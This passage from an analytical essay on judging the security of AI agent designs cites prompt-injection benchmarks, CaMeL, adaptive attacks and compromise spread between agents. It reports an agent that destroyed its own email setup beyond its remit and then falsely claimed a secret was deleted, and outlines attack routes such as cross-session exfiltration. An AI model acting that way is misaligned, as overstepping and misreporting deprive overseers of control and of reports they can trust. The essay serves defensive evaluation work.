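3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

In the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, each of two users apparently shows that they could read a message meant only for them. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe described the protocol to a program that searches all the states a system can reach. He included an intruder who could intercept, replay and invent messages, and who was also a legitimate user of the network. The program found that if Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest user, he can pass her messages on to Bob and convince Bob that he is Alice. The protocol was 17 years old by then, and another paper had published a proof of it that Lowe calls incorrect.

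Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. The program then found no attack on a system with one initiator and one responder, each able to take part in a single run. A larger system might still have been vulnerable, so Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one. His conclusion lists the assumptions, such as that an intruder can't guess keys. He adds that the proof is invalid for one common way of encrypting long messages, because an intruder might be able to split an encrypted message into parts.

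Lowe found the attack by analysing the design, without an implementation. As Paulson points out, Needham and Schroeder had stated that their protocol was for users who choose to communicate securely, and their attacker controlled the network without being one of its users. The attack is impossible under those assumptions. Like the reply that the company trusts Norland, this defence of the protocol is logically sound, but it is little help to anyone with a dishonest user on their network or a dishonest supplier.

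Paulson (1997), in *Mechanized proofs of security protocols*, later used a proof checker to study the original and repaired protocols, and the properties he could prove showed how they differed. The analysis took him 30 hours, a modest amount of time for a protocol of three messages, but an agent with dozens of tools would presumably take much longer.

### TLS 1.3 and a design that kept changing

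The designers of TLS, which protects most web traffic, used to repair it after each published attack, but for version 1.3 they invited researchers to analyse the drafts. In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled revision 10 with a tool called Tamarin and proved that it met its goals for exchanging keys and confirming identities. They then added a feature to the model that the working group wanted, which let a client prove its identity later in a connection, and found that an attacker in the middle could impersonate the client to a server.

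The cause was that the client's signature wasn't tied closely enough to one particular connection. Somebody had already proposed including more information in the signature, but the working group didn't know this was strictly necessary. Revision 11 added that information. The fix only required editing a draft, whereas after release it would have meant updating software all over the world. This is probably the best case for analysing a design before anyone adopts it, and a clear example of a proved property that no longer held after an addition.

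The proof for revision 10 soon became outdated. By draft 21, TLS 1.3 had changed so much that Cremers, Horvat and colleagues considered it effectively a very different protocol and built a new model, described in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*. They covered six of the eight security properties that the specification requires and proved most of the requirements. They also found that a server can silently reject a client's proof of identity, so the client can't be sure whether the server has accepted it. To show how the model related to the design, they published a copy of the specification with notes on which parts they had modelled and which they had simplified, and few reviewers of agent designs get anything as helpful.

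### KRACK, Spectre and what the models left out

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, a set of attacks on WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi. Earlier proofs had established that the WPA2 handshake kept the encryption key secret and confirmed the identity of both sides. Both results still held, but the proofs hadn't modelled when a device installs the key. An attacker could make a device reinstall a key already in use, which reset a counter whose values should never repeat under the same key. The weakness was in the standard itself, so a more detailed analysis of the design could have found it.

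seL4 is an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. In 2013, researchers proved that it prevented programs from obtaining information they had no right to see. About four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in execution time, because processors run some instructions in advance on a guess. Böhme treats this as another property that nobody had thought to require, like the removal of cropped image data. The theorem was still valid for its model, which didn't include this timing behaviour. But someone who didn't know what the processor was doing could not have found the problem by studying the kernel's rules, however carefully.

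Böhme still counts seL4 among the most secure systems because its proof excluded whole classes of flaws. The payment agent's proof excludes one class, single payments above €5,000 without approval. The proof models only approvals and payments with their amounts, so it can't be used to detect that the agent is copying a competitor's prices into the reference line of a €200 payment.

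## Simulations: which results are findings and which are inputs

Proofs show what can and can't happen, but a company considering the payment agent also wants to know amounts, such as how many requests the manager would get on a busy day or how far the damage would spread if a fraudster took over one of the company's other agents. Before the system is built, a designer can write a program that imitates it and count what happens. The results look like measurements, so readers can easily forget that someone chose the numbers that went in.

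### The parts of a simulation

A security simulation has four parts. For the payment agent they could be:

- A model of the defence, such as the gate's checks on the account and the amount.
- A model of the attacker, such as fraudsters who send invoices with their own account numbers.
- A model of the surroundings, including honest suppliers, the clerk, the manager and the bank.
- Parameters, such as 500 invoices a day, of which 1% are fraudulent, and a manager who approves one forged invoice in ten.

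People also call emulators and benchmarks simulations, though neither is a prototype of the design itself. An emulator imitates one component closely enough to work with real, unmodified software. For example, a fake bank might accept requests in the real bank's format. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

Many evaluations combine these. *LITMUS* (2026) classifies InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, three benchmarks of attacks on agents that use tools, as simulated environments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) places 34 of 40 benchmarks in the "sandboxed" category, in which agents act in an isolated test environment. An evaluation could therefore run a real prototype against a benchmark's attacks in an imitation inbox. It helps to ask which of the four parts are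 real, which are copies of something real and which are invented.

### Could the result have come out otherwise?

Suppose a designer simulates 1,000 fraudulent invoices that all give unlisted accounts, and reports that the gate stopped 100% of fraud. This result was certain before the simulation ran, because the gate blocks every payment to an unlisted account. The simulation also leaves out the clerk who lists the accounts, so the figure would be the same even if he listed every account number that a fraudster emailed to him.

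A simulated result counts as a finding if no one could have seen it in the inputs before running the simulation, and if a bad design would have produced a different result. A program's output always follows from its inputs, including any random numbers, just as a theorem follows from its assumptions, so a result can be a finding even though the inputs determine it.

The repaired gate, which sends the manager any payment that takes a supplier's 30-day total above €5,000, gives a more useful result. An honest supplier who bills €2,000 a week needs approval for every invoice from the third one on. With 200 such suppliers, the manager would get 200 requests a week, or 40 every working day. A designer who added the rule to catch one dishonest supplier may not have expected so many. When invoices vary in size and timing, the calculation is tedious by hand, so a short program helps. The program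 could also use the company's invoices from last year instead of invented suppliers.

### The proof times in the Aegis simulation

In Adapala and Alugubelly's simulation of the Aegis Protocol, generating the zero-knowledge proof that an action obeys the rules took a median of 2.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds.

The simulation drew these times from a log-normal distribution, a common choice for durations because it never produces a negative number and allows for the occasional very slow case. Its parameters were μ = 1.025 and σ = 0.145, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. From these, anyone can calculate both results without running the simulation:

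median = e^μ = e^1.025 ≈ 2.79 seconds

standard deviation = e^(μ + σ²/2) × √(e^(σ²) − 1) ≈ 2.817 × 0.1458 ≈ 0.41 seconds

The simulation returned what Adapala and Alugubelly had put into it. The match suggests that the program samples and records numbers correctly, which is worth checking, but it isn't evidence that a real agent would need 2.79 seconds. Any evidence for that is in the cryptographic benchmarks they used to calibrate the simulation.

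A simulation could have added information if the agents had to share computers. If 1,000 agents each needed one proof a minute, they would create about 2,800 seconds of work every minute, enough to keep 47 processors busy. With 50 processors, waiting times would depend on how the requests bunched together, so μ and σ alone would not determine them.

Adapala and Alugubelly also varied the proof times by 20% in each direction. Multiplying every time by 0.8 or 1.2 multiplies the median by the same factor, so the medians should be near 2.23 and 3.34 seconds. They report 2.71 and 2.88 seconds without explaining the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because even with 100 proofs the median would typically vary by only about 0.05 seconds. The reported changes are close to 3%, which would fit if the 20% applied to only about a sixth of the proof time, but that is a guess. Without an explanation,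 these figures don't show that the result is insensitive to proof speed.

### Zero successes in 20,000 trials

The other main result is that none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded. Zero successes doesn't mean that the success rate is zero, and statisticians have a shortcut for how high it could still be. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

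p ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 20,000 = 0.015%

By the rule of three, if the success rate were above 0.015%, the chance of 20,000 failures in a row would be less than 5%.

Even a rate that low could matter to someone who receives a lot of email. A fraudster who made 10,000 attempts, each with a 0.015% chance, would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks like the simulated ones, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. An adaptive attacker who failed 9,999 times and then found a message that worked would keep sending that message. His success rate over the first 10,000 attempts would be 0.01%, but over the next 10,000 it could be close to 100%.

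The meaning of the zero also depends on how the program decides whether an attack has succeeded. If it contains a rule that forged messages always fail, one trial with a forged message is as informative as 20,000. If it builds each message and runs it through working versions of the protocol's checks, a mistake in the protocol could let a forged message through, so the zero would be stronger evidence. Readers can tell which case applies by finding the line of code that makes this decision. In either case, the simulation could not have revealed mistakes in real cryptographic libraries, because the attempt to integrate them had failed. Adapala and Alugubelly describe the evaluation as early-stage.

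### Replaying attacks against real rules

A simulation can also use the defence's own code as its model of the defence. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an authorisation layer outside the language model that records the kinds of action an agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, but not both in one session.

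Muruaga implemented the layer and tested it on InjecAgent, which has 544 cases of data stealing and 510 of direct harm. Each case comes with a record of what the agent has done so far, and the program decides whether to permit the attacker's next action. No language model takes part. The attack success rates were:

| Rules in force | Data stealing | Direct harm | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
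| All | 0% | 60.4% | 29.2% |
| All except one forbidden pair | 39.9% | 82.0% | 60.2% |

The first row is an assumption, because the replay has the model always obey the attacker. That is a sensible way to test the rules by themselves, but a company shouldn't expect the same fall from 100%, because many attacks fail against real models. Muruaga cites a competition in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models.

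The fall to 0% for data stealing follows almost directly from the rule. To steal data, the agent has to read it and then send it somewhere, and the rule forbids that pair. Muruaga had also proved that no forbidden outcome can occur if the list of pairs is complete. The replay did test whether the program assigned each tool to the right kind of action. This failed on Agent Security Bench, where 60 of 200 "stealthy" attacks got through because two tools for exporting data were labeled "write" instead of "send". The correct label would have blocked them, as Muruaga points out, but in a real company someone would have to label every tool correctly.

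The 60.4% for direct harm is more informative because it shows a limit of the rule, which works by forbidding combinations of actions. These attacks need only one permitted action, so there is no combination to forbid. Stopping them requires checking the details of the action, such as who receives a payment, which Muruaga places outside the design's scope. The payment gate does check the payee and the amount.

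Muruaga's layer would be awkward to add to the payment agent, however, because the agent reads the confidential ledger before every payment, and each payment's reference line sends text to someone outside the company. A rule against reading and then sending would stop a dishonest supplier from getting his competitors' prices through the reference line, but it would also stop the agent from paying anyone. Muruaga's design allows an exemption when the declared task requires both actions, but the exemption would make the leak possible again.

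The last row of the table shows that leaving one pair off the list let 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks through. That figure isn't a forecast, because it depends on how many InjecAgent cases use the missing pair, but it is a good reason to ask who wrote the list and how they checked that it was complete.

InjecAgent's attacks also can't measure how much the rules hinder honest users, because a layer that refused every action would score 0% in every column. In separate tests with a live model on AgentDojo, Muruaga found that the layer reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions.

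Muruaga also tried attacks designed with full knowledge of the system. Of 24 variants aimed at forbidden outcomes, one succeeded, by reading the data in one session and sending it in another. The record restarts with each session, so an attacker can wait for a new session before sending the data. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation and notes that no outside team attacked the design.

### How a compromise spreads between agents

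Suppose the company has many agents that send each other requests, and a fraudster takes over one of them. Each compromised agent contacts five others, and each of those accepts the malicious instruction with probability p and becomes compromised too. On average, one compromised agent produces

R = 5 × p

new ones. If p is below 0.2, R is below 1, so each generation is smaller on average than the one before and the compromise eventually dies out. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infectious diseases.

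| p | R | Average number compromised in total | Chance that it dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | No limit until it runs out of agents | 32% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | No limit until it runs out of agents | 4% |

The totals for the first two rows come from 1 / (1 − R) and include the first agent. The chances in the last two rows come from solving q = (1 − p + p × q)⁵, where q is the probability that a compromise starting from one agent dies out.

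Some of these results are hard to guess in advance. A compromise that dies out can still reach ten agents, and when p is 0.3, one that grows on average still has about a one in three chance of dying out. A designer who saw only one simulated outbreak die out could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Limiting the number of agents each agent can contact is a possible countermeasure. In the model, a limit of three gives an R of 0.9 even when p is 0.3. This could be easier to arrange than making the agents harder to deceive.

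The threshold of 0.2 is a conditional result, like the guarantee from a proof. Establishing it requires no measurements, but it doesn't show whether real agents are above or below it.

Measurements of p are hard to find. In BAD-ACTS, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, one compromised agent tries to get others to carry out harmful actions. Across eight language models and five agent systems, the compromised agent's success rate ranged from 3% to 53%. These rates don't measure p, because an agent that carries out one harmful action doesn't necessarily go on to recruit five more. If they were values of p, R would be between 0.15 and 2.65, so the compromise would die out in some systems and could spread through others. Larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, so a measured p might change when the company upgraded its model.

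Researchers also have to decide what counts as accepting. In *SafeClawBench* (2026), people reviewed 240 attacks on agents. They judged 147 (61.3%) successful based on what the agent wrote, but found evidence of harm in only 63 (26.3%). A test that counted agents that merely agreed to a malicious request could produce a value of p more than twice as high as one that counted only agents that acted on it.

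The model also assumes that each agent decides independently. If all the company's agents use the same language model, a message that works on one will probably work on the rest. In an extreme case, 15% of malicious messages work on every agent and the others work on none. The average p is 0.15, which is below the threshold, but about one attack in seven takes over every agent it can reach. An attacker who can test several messages on his own copy of the model will send one that works. He can also send more than one message. If an agent accepts each message independently with probability 0.1, the chance that it accepts at least one of three is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

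### Checking a simulation against the real thing

Validating a simulation means comparing it with what it imitates. Nobody can do this for the whole payment agent before it exists, but the company can do it for much of what the agent will work with. It has records of past invoices, and many banks offer a test version of their payment interface. It could also have someone email the clerk a fake change of bank details and see whether he phones the supplier.

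Trying the real interface seems to be worth the trouble. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a suite of office software, with the originals on 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. One set of simulated tools relied only on Lark's documentation, and the other also used observations of how the real tools behaved. On two measures of text similarity, the second set's responses were about three times as close to the real ones. The documentation-only versions tended to return generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. A designer working from the bank's manual could make the same mistake, and errors matter for security because an agent has to decide what to do after a refusal. (Similar text doesn't guarantee that a tool does the right thing, so this is only part of a validation.)

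A simulation that matches one real system may not match another. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) grades how well evidence from a test environment supports a claim about the intended environment. In one example, a detector catches attacks on SWaT, a physical testbed for water treatment with real controllers, and someone infers that it will protect a different water plant. The paper grades this evidence "Weak" because the test attacks may not represent those the plant will face and the results may not transfer. In an example closer to the payment agent, an agent performs well with sandboxed tools, and someone infers that it will operate safely on real accounts. The paper grades the evidence that permission gates would contain the agent's authority over those accounts "Absent". *AI Sandboxes* adds that running more scenarios doesn't make up for such gaps, which also applies to the 20,000 attacks on the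 Aegis Protocol.

When nobody can measure an input, the next best option is sensitivity analysis, which varies the input over a plausible range to see whether the conclusion changes. It is best to vary several inputs together. In the spread model, suppose the designer's best guess is five contacts and p = 0.16, which gives R = 0.8. Raising only p to 0.19 gives R = 0.95, and raising only the contacts to six gives R = 0.96, so the compromise still dies out in both cases. Making both changes gives R = 1.14, and the compromise can spread.

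Sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs that a simulation has. Someone could try every value of p between 0 and 1 and never discover that agents using the same language model tend to make the same mistake, because the simulation treats their decisions as independent. A reviewer who knew nothing about programming might still notice this problem from a plain description of the simulation.

### Language models that play the tools

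*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) distinguishes three ways to provide an agent with tools for training or testing. Developers can connect it to the real tools, build imitations that read and change a stored record, or have a language model make up the tools' responses. The third way is attractive for a design that hasn't been built, because the model can simulate a bank, a ledger and a supplier from a one-paragraph description.

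An early example was ToolEmu, which in 2024 used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. According to Li and colleagues, this took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for real sandboxes. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures it found as real-world risks, and the rest were false alarms. That percentage covers only the failures ToolEmu reported, so it doesn't show how many it missed. For a company about to connect an agent to its bank account, missed failures are probably more expensive than the engineering time wasted on false alarms.

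More recent models have trouble keeping track of what has changed, which is a basic part of the job. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tool calls from 167 environments. For each call, a model received the tool's code and the complete state of the environment, and had to predict the tool's response and every change to the state. The researchers then compared its prediction with the result of running the code.

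When the tool call changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time. When something changed, they got the whole state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. With exactly five changes, no model got more than 4% of the states right. The written responses were often much more accurate. GLM-5, for example, gave exactly the right response in 81.7% of the calls that changed something, but the right state in only 21.3%. When four of the models got the state wrong on calls with three or more changes, their response was still perfect at least half the time. In those cases, an agent would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

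The models would probably do better in use than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues required an exact match, although some values, such as timestamps, depend on when the code runs, and they ran the models without extended reasoning modes. Some of the groups were also very small. But the test was easier than simulating an unbuilt design, where there is no code to show the model and, in a longer simulation, each mistake would affect the next step. Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for this work. It got the state right in 45.3% of all 400 cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven, but its accuracy was also close to zero with five or more changes.

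A single payment by the payment agent could change the bank balance, the ledger, the supplier's 30-day total and the log. Suppose a language model simulates the bank and the gate, and Norland sends its three invoices for €4,000. The model replies "payment completed" to the first request but doesn't update the 30-day total. The second payment then goes through without the manager's approval, and the tester concludes that the repaired rule doesn't work. In another run, the model might treat large totals as suspicious and refuse an honest supplier who is well under the limit. Neither result would be evidence of whether the rule works. The tester could avoid the problem by writing the gate, the totals and the ledger as ordinary code and using the language model only to write the suppliers' emails.

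## What building and attacking a system adds

A tester who writes the gate, the totals and the ledger as ordinary code has begun to build the payment agent. A sceptic would say that useful evidence about effectiveness starts only then, because everything earlier was about a description of the agent.

### The sceptic's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a design reduces successful attacks depends on real code, on how a real model behaves and on what real attackers try.
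2. A design-only evaluation observes none of these.
3. So it gives no evidence that the design is effective.

The first premise is true, but it leaves out the design itself. Norland's three invoices for €4,000 get past the original gate however well someone programs it, because the rule itself is flawed. A flaw found on paper is therefore evidence against the design's effectiveness.

The second premise is too strong. An evaluator can't observe the finished payment agent, but she can observe many of its parts. Cryptographers have spent decades attacking the standard signature schemes. The company has last year's invoices, and the clerk already works there. Muruaga's replay of recorded attacks ran the real authorisation code. But nobody can yet observe how the parts behave together, and problems often come from their interaction, as with the program that saved on bank fees by bundling payments.

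The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true, because surviving a hostile review is some evidence that a design is effective. Glaring flaws on paper are common in ineffective designs and rare in effective ones.

Surviving a hostile review may not be much evidence that the finished system will be effective. Suppose a system is effective if and only if its design and implementation are both sound, and that 40% of sound designs get a sound implementation. (This figure is invented, like the earlier ones for reviews.) The hostile review raised the probability that the design is sound from 30% to about 50%, so the probability that the finished system is effective rises from 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% to about 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%. Even a review that removed all doubt about the design could raise it only to 40%.

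The sceptic is right only that there is a limit to what a design's description can show. Studying the description more carefully can't make anyone more confident that a programmer will follow it. It also can't show how much money the company would save, because that depends on how often fraudsters try and how often they fool the model and the staff.

### CORAL's design and CORAL's server

There is little evidence about how often good designs are implemented badly, but one study rated several protocols and then attacked some of them. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) compared three sets of rules for messages between agents: CORAL, ACP and Google's A2A. They used code review, threat modelling and earlier research to rate each protocol on 14 kinds of vulnerability. Then they ran nine attacks against CORAL's official server, 50 times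 each.

For six of the vulnerabilities, readers can compare CORAL's rating with a clear test result:

| Vulnerability | Rating before the test | Result on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Weak authentication | Partly protected | Attack succeeded |
| Permissions that are too broad | Partly protected | Attack succeeded |
| False identities | Partly protected | Attack succeeded |
| Exposure of data to other sessions | Partly protected | Server blocked it |
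| Tampering with messages | Partly protected | Server blocked it |
| Flooding the server with requests | Vulnerable | Attack succeeded |

The rating "partly protected" turned out to cover both complete failures and complete successes. CORAL got that rating for 11 of the 14 vulnerabilities, so readers could learn very little from the rating.

The analysis behind the ratings was more useful. It had asked whether CORAL would let in a client without the right credentials, and whether it would check that an agent belonged to the conversation it was joining. The server failed on both points in every trial. The earlier analysis had found the right questions, but only the running server could answer them. (The other 49 trials added little to the first, because faulty code of this kind usually fails the same way every time.)

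Louck and colleagues conclude that CORAL's architecture is robust but its implementation is flawed. It isn't always easy to tell whether the design or the code is at fault. The payment agent's description requires a signature on every request from another agent, and a programmer could satisfy it literally by accepting a valid signature from anyone. The designer might call that a coding error, and the programmer might reply that the description never specified whose signature to accept.

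A defense that worked can also depend on a part that failed. CORAL's server blocked tampering because it rejects any message that doesn't come through an open connection, but Louck and colleagues warn that the flaws in how the server checks connections undermine this protection.

The ACP results are a different kind of evidence. Louck and colleagues wrote their own simulation of ACP and deliberately made it check only some of the signatures, because the protocol makes signatures optional. Altered and repeated messages then got through. This result seems inevitable, since a system can't detect a change using a signature it doesn't check. The conclusion that optional signatures are risky is reasonable, but a reader could have reached it from the specification.

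The paper's assessment of A2A relies entirely on the literature. Its overall exposure scores (12 for A2A, 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL) come from a literature review, a simulation and a real server, so they aren't a reliable ranking.

### Two weeks with live agents

Louck and colleagues tested for vulnerabilities they had already listed, while Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, invited people to look for any vulnerability. They gave agents email accounts, a chat server, memory that lasted between conversations and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches.

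Some of these failures were predictable from a description of the system. The agents obeyed most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Nothing outside the model checked who was asking, so this is another case of the confused deputy problem.

Other failures would have been much harder to foresee. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it wiped its own email setup. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Two agents that had instructions to reply to each other were still talking at least nine days later. People also behaved in surprising ways. One owner panicked at what looked like a runaway conversation and shut an agent down, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

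For the payment agent, the false report is probably the most important of these. After the gate refused a forged invoice, the agent could record it as paid. Norland would then wait for its money while the ledger showed no debt. The designer could prevent this by letting only the bank's confirmations mark an invoice as paid. Once someone has seen a failure like this in a live system, any reviewer can add it to a walkthrough of a design that hasn't been built yet.

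Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. Their agents had no restrictions on which tools they used, and some had administrator rights. The breaches show what can happen without something like the payment gate, but the study didn't test a design that has one.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that researchers proposed and built in 2025, shows that a structural argument can get much right and still leave questions open. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL separates planning from reading. One model writes the plan as a program and never processes untrusted content. A second model extracts values from content such as emails but can't give instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the program, attaches permissions to every value and checks a policy whenever the program calls a tool. A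 hidden instruction can therefore change a value, such as an account number, but can't add a step to the plan.

Attack tests mostly support this argument. In *DRIFT* (2025), 30.7% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none succeeded against one using CaMeL. In *CapLite* (2026), which used small models, 20 of 13,935 attacks (about 0.14%) got past CaMeL.

The argument doesn't establish how useful the agent will be. Tallam cites a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, against 84% for an undefended agent. With a smaller model, *DRIFT* measured 35.4% against 48.3%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to the payment agent's work. With CaMeL's policies on, GPT-5.2 completed the task in 18 of 48 runs (37.5%), about half the rate with the policies off. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, so the true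 rate could be much higher or lower.

The cost of running CaMeL varies even more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and *ToolFence* (2026) also measured it, with these results (tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for):

| Paper | Model | Measure | CaMeL compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o | Input tokens for the median task | 2.8 times |
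| *CapLite* | Small models | Tokens per task | 3.3 times |
| *DRIFT* | GPT-4o-mini | Total tokens | 7.4 times |
| *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max | Time per task | 13 times |

All of these papers propose a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL for speed. A company would still have to test CaMeL with its own model and tasks to find out whether it is fast enough.

Building CaMeL also revealed problems that a diagram would not show. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL needs extra documentation for its tools before it is reasonably useful. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write a program for that output before seeing it. Someone walking through the design carefully might have caught this by asking what format the ledger returns. They could not have found the unexpected behaviour that *The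 LLMbda Calculus* reports in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks data, because the interpreter had to be written first.

### Tasks that change along the way

A plan made in advance works best if nothing unexpected happens. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, involving shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first.

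CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four main models. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that does nothing would get the same score. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53% of the tasks. DRIFT, which can revise its constraints as it runs, completed 30%, and Progent, which controls access to each tool, completed 7%. The ProtectAI filter completed none because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

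CaMeL's zero may partly reflect how the researchers set it up, given how much it depends on its tool descriptions. It also reflects their choice of tasks. If a defence completes a share u of the fixed tasks and none of the changing ones, and a share s of all tasks are changing, it completes

u × (1 − s)

of the total. With u at 80%, this is 75% if 6% of the tasks change, 56% if 30% do, and zero if they all do. Neither benchmark can supply the right s for a particular company. Most of the payment agent's work is fixed, but an invoice for a half-delivered order might need different steps. The company could count last year's invoices to see how common these are. So the general weakness was visible on paper, and the company could estimate its importance before building anything.

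Li and colleagues used one fixed style of attack, which they acknowledge is weak against the newest models. *AgentDyn* is therefore better evidence about whether defences are usable than about whether they are secure.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence can have working code and good test results and still fail against an attacker who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks against published defences that had looked strong. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 defences in one study and all eight in another.

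The attackers in such studies sometimes know everything about the defence, but a real fraudster may not. *AutoDojo* (2026) therefore tried a method that makes only a few attempts to improve each attack. One of the ten defences it tested was PIGuard, a classifier for detecting injected instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28% of the adaptive ones succeed.

In the earlier tests of these defences, the attacker never learned from failure, a weakness shared by the 20,000 simulated attacks on the Aegis Protocol. A test on a running system doesn't automatically include real attackers, though the sceptic is right that effectiveness depends on them.

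How much adaptation raises attack success is harder to determine. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, for a small model, the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% across defences with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive attacks covered a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable, so some of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

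The kind of defence seems to matter a lot. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, changing its approach over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code that inspected each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* likewise found that some defences that constrain the system around the model still gave protection.

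A reviewer who knows only that a design puts its check in fixed code outside the model has some reason to expect it to do better against adaptive attackers than a design that asks the model to be careful. This is the best reply to the sceptic. The payment gate is such a check, but the expectation applies only to what the gate checks, which doesn't include the payment's reference line.

An adaptive attacker will also look for the part of a defence that isn't fixed code. Progent enforces its rules with ordinary software but lets a language model update them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent's developers attacked this update mechanism and succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. Those rates are low, but they may be weaker evidence than an independent test because the developers were attacking their own defence.

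A reviewer can look for the equivalent part of a design on paper. A fraudster who had read the payment agent's design would write to the clerk instead of attacking the gate.

### The Five-Plane architecture

Tallam's Five-Plane architecture is somewhere between a paper design and a built system. Its "reasoning plane" decides whether an agent may take an action, and four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision. The paper supports its claims in several ways:

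- It argues from worked examples that the design "forecloses", or rules out, seven threats. Tallam doesn't claim that the examples prove the design secure.
- It states four invariants, including one that limits an agent's authority to what everyone in the chain of delegation holds. It gives structural arguments for them but no formal proofs.
- It reports measurements of the policy engine's core, with models in place of the agent and the four enforcement planes.
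- It leaves a test of the full system to later work.

The paper is unusually clear about what supports each claim, and some of its measurements are real findings. The engine took an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision, and a clumsy design could have been much slower. These times don't include what real networks and databases would need to carry out the decision.

The detection rate for deleted log records is also easy to misread, because it depends on the length of the log. The architecture links the records in a chain, so that deleting one leaves a visible break. In 2,000 trials, the program deleted one record at random, and the basic chain revealed the deletion 88.2% of the time. Tallam explains that the misses were deletions of the last record, which no later record refers to. In a log with n records, a random deletion hits the last one with probability 1/n, so the result suggests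 that the test logs had about 1 / (1 − 0.882) ≈ 8.5 records. Logs with 1,000 records would have given 99.9%. But an attacker wouldn't delete at random, and if he deleted the last record, the basic chain would never reveal it, however long the log was. Tallam's remedy is to certify the end of the chain regularly, and with this addition the program detected all 2,000 deletions.

The largest uncertainty is whether anyone can install the design as described. It needs access to seven points in an agent's operation, but the only one available in all current agent software is the moment when the agent uses a tool. Few systems let outside software inspect the agent's plan, yet according to Tallam's table, the defences against four of the seven threats, including prompt injection, rely at least partly on that inspection. A reader of only the worked examples might not realise how much of the protection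 could be missing in practice.

The evaluation plan is the most useful part for other designers to copy. It has 11 measures, including the share of attacks that the system stops and the share of legitimate actions that it wrongly blocks. It would also compare the system with four existing kinds of defence, one of them CaMeL-style. Tallam predicts that an implementation will be safer than these defences and at least as useful. The prediction would be wrong if a CaMeL-style defence stopped as many attacks and completed more tasks.

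The plan still leaves some ways for the design to avoid failing. The share of actions sent to a human should fall within a target band, but the plan doesn't set the band. One measure of usefulness is the share of tasks for which a company could actually deploy the agent. Tallam assumes this share is near zero for an ungoverned agent in a regulated business. On that assumption, almost any governance makes agents more useful by this measure, so the result could hardly count against the design.

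### Three predictions for the payment agent

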